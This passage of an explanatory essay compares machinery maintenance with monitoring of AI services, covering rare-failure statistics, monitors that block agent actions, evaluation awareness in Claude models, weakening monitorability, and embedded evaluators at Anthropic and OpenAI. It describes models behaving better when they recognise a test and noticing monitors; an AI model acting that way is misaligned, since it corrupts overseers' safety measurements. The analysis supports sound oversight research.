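- operations, or whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors, or how people and the system affect each other
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and standards
- large-scale effects on people.

Claude's routing fault began in the second category and caused harm in the first. If a company gives the two jobs to separate teams, one could watch server speed and the other test scores, with nobody comparing the two. Rao and colleagues also describe logs fragmented across distributed systems, which would make that comparison harder.

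Many of the other problems in the report also occur in maintenance. The correct answers needed to check a system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly, which was also a problem for the engineers who found a metal particle in a helicopter gearbox.

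The report collects practitioners' views, which two reviewers sorted into themes, so it can't show how often deployed systems degrade or which problem does the most damage. It also doesn't offer a validated method or set a required level of performance. It mentions a 2025 White House budget office memorandum that covers continuous monitoring by federal agencies, but the military audits showed that having a policy does not ensure that anyone measures the results.

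The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains how to monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and code. It is similarly cautious, warning that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

### Lessons with evidence and lessons by inference

The table separates what people have seen or tried on clinical models and AI services from what is still an argument by analogy.

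| Lesson from maintenance | Evidence elsewhere | Status for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| An average can hide a serious fault in a small group | Claude's routing fault | Seen in one service |
| A routine change can break a system or outdate its monitor | The workload change at Anthropic; worries about vendors' rapid releases in Rao and colleagues | First part seen once, second part expert opinion |
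| Correct labels are late or missing | Literature and workshops covered by Rao and colleagues | Widely reported, effect rarely measured |
| Acting on an alarm hides the outcome | Treatment for sepsis | Established for clinical models, inference for AI agents |
| Experts who check a sample can find what routine measures miss | OpenAI's testers and GPT-4o | One case, with no comparison of methods |
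| Rare, serious failures leave too few events to count | Arithmetic | Inference |

In a large AI service, failures that are rare per task can still be frequent in total. If an agent does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a service that handles a million tasks a day will have about ten such failures daily. That is enough to learn from, provided someone can find them.

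Suppose ten of a day's million tasks fail, and an automatic monitor flags 1,000 tasks, including nine of the failures. Its precision is 0.9%, which experts could estimate by reading a sample of the flagged tasks. Recall is much harder to estimate, because experts who read a random 1,000 of the other 999,000 tasks would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of finding the missed failure. Random checks, the AI counterpart of teardown inspections, would therefore work well for measuring false alarms and common faults but be nearly useless for measuring rare misses.

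To measure rare misses, engineers can plant known failures and count how many the monitor catches, as the US Army did when it put damaged bearings on test stands. AI companies have begun to try this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors. As with bearings, a monitor may catch every failure that testers think of and still miss one that arises by itself.

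Censoring by intervention should affect AI agents too. A common safeguard is a monitor, a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. Once it has blocked an action, nobody sees whether harm would have followed. If developers train the monitor on its own blocked cases, they risk treating every blocked action as dangerous, the same error fraud analysts make when they count every blocked account as fraudulent. Unlike mechanics, though, developers can read the blocked command, or run the agent again in an isolated copy of the system and let it finish.

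### Where machines are a poor guide

A strong argument against the analogy is that tests of a model can be repeated. Engineers can ask a model the same thousand questions before and after every update, at little cost, whereas a gearbox wears out only once. A released model also does not wear out physically. When a server setting has made a service worse, ordinary software testing may be a better guide than anything in the maintenance literature. Such testing only works if the test questions pass through the same servers as customers' requests and cover the behaviour that has changed.

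Failure can also be harder to define for clinical models and AI services than for machinery. A seized bearing is clearly a failure, but sepsis has competing definitions, and experts may disagree about whether a chatbot gave good advice on a difficult letter. Some AI tasks do have clear outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests or a forecast eventually proves correct. For these tasks, recall, precision and late labels mean much the same as they do for a gearbox. For open-ended advice, a company must first define a bad answer, and a change in that definition can look like a change in the model.

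Some developers ask another AI model to grade the answers, which makes it practical to grade large samples. Participants at a NIST workshop asked how such grading should fit with human review. Experts would still have to check a sample of the grades, because a grader similar to the model it grades can make the same mistakes.

Unlike bearings, users also adapt to a model's failures, and this can hide a decline in its performance. Suppose 70% of requests are easy and a model handles 90% of them well, while 30% are hard and it handles half of them well. Its overall success rate is 78%. An update then cuts success on hard requests to 30%, and half of the users with hard requests leave. The overall success rate rises to 79% because a smaller share of the remaining requests are hard.

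The workshops raised a related problem, "interpretive drift", in which people change their behaviour as they get used to a system. Participants also expected pop-up surveys to attract mainly unhappy users, or nobody. Users' reactions matter in maintenance too, since sailors ignored prompts they had reason to distrust, but their distrust did not change how fast the ship's pumps wore out. A chatbot's inputs come from its users, so a change in their trust can also change the inputs.

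The biggest difference is that a model may recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, discusses figures Anthropic published for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Investigators used tools that examine a model's internal activity, and another model scored each test conversation from 1 to 10 for signs of awareness. In 43% of conversations the score was 6 or more, which means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. For three other recent Claude models, the share was between 32% and 36%.

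These figures do not show whether the model behaved better or worse because of it. As cheema points out, the published results say little about the direction or size of the effect, and Anthropic's stated aim is for Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. The effect could be small. But if it is large, it can corrupt a trend as well as a single score. Let m be the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use and a the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose it behaves perfectly in those. The test then measures

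(1 − a) · m

If m is 1% and a rises from 30% to 90%, the measured rate falls from 0.7% to 0.1%. The model appears seven times safer, although its behaviour in service has not changed.

An AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, a problem that maintenance systems don't have. Measuring a bearing doesn't change how it behaves, so engineers can make a rig test fairer by making the damage more realistic. Making an AI test more realistic helps only until the next model can distinguish it from real use.

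UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI models are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Monitors commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so a monitor that worked on last year's model may work less well on this year's. A similar problem occurs when new software on an aircraft makes its alarm filters outdated, but a new AI model may also be better at noticing the monitor. This comparison is based on tests of AI systems rather than on inference from machines.

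### Evaluators inside the AI companies

The Pentagon's auditors could demand records, even if the military services had not kept the right ones, but outside evaluators of AI have had to negotiate for access. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the model and its raw reasoning, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published results. Anthropic could similarly veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review of its August report. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers worked from the report alone and could not check it against the underlying records.

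In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes.

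Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this and list the kinds of evidence affected. Readers therefore know that an independent group saw the records and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

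OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's task is the closest of the four to taking apart gearboxes that triggered no alarm to look for missed faults. It is to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for misbehaviour that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed.

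Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and use inside the company. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose earlier in development.

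Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access in the pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

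Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's limits. Transluce staff will have six weeks, due to start in early December 2026, to review the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access and can request redactions. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation, and it takes no payment.

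An experiment on AI systems supports the evaluators' demand for access. Researchers asked several teams to find an objective hidden in a model. According to Rao and colleagues, success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data. The team without the data failed, though this was a small exercise with a planted objective.

Detecting a decline takes at least two comparable measurements, so access alone is not enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies and was designed to be repeated periodically, regardless of when they release new models. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. If it finds more problems than the first, Transluce will need to rerun some of the original checks unchanged to learn whether the tests have got worse or the evaluators simply had more access.
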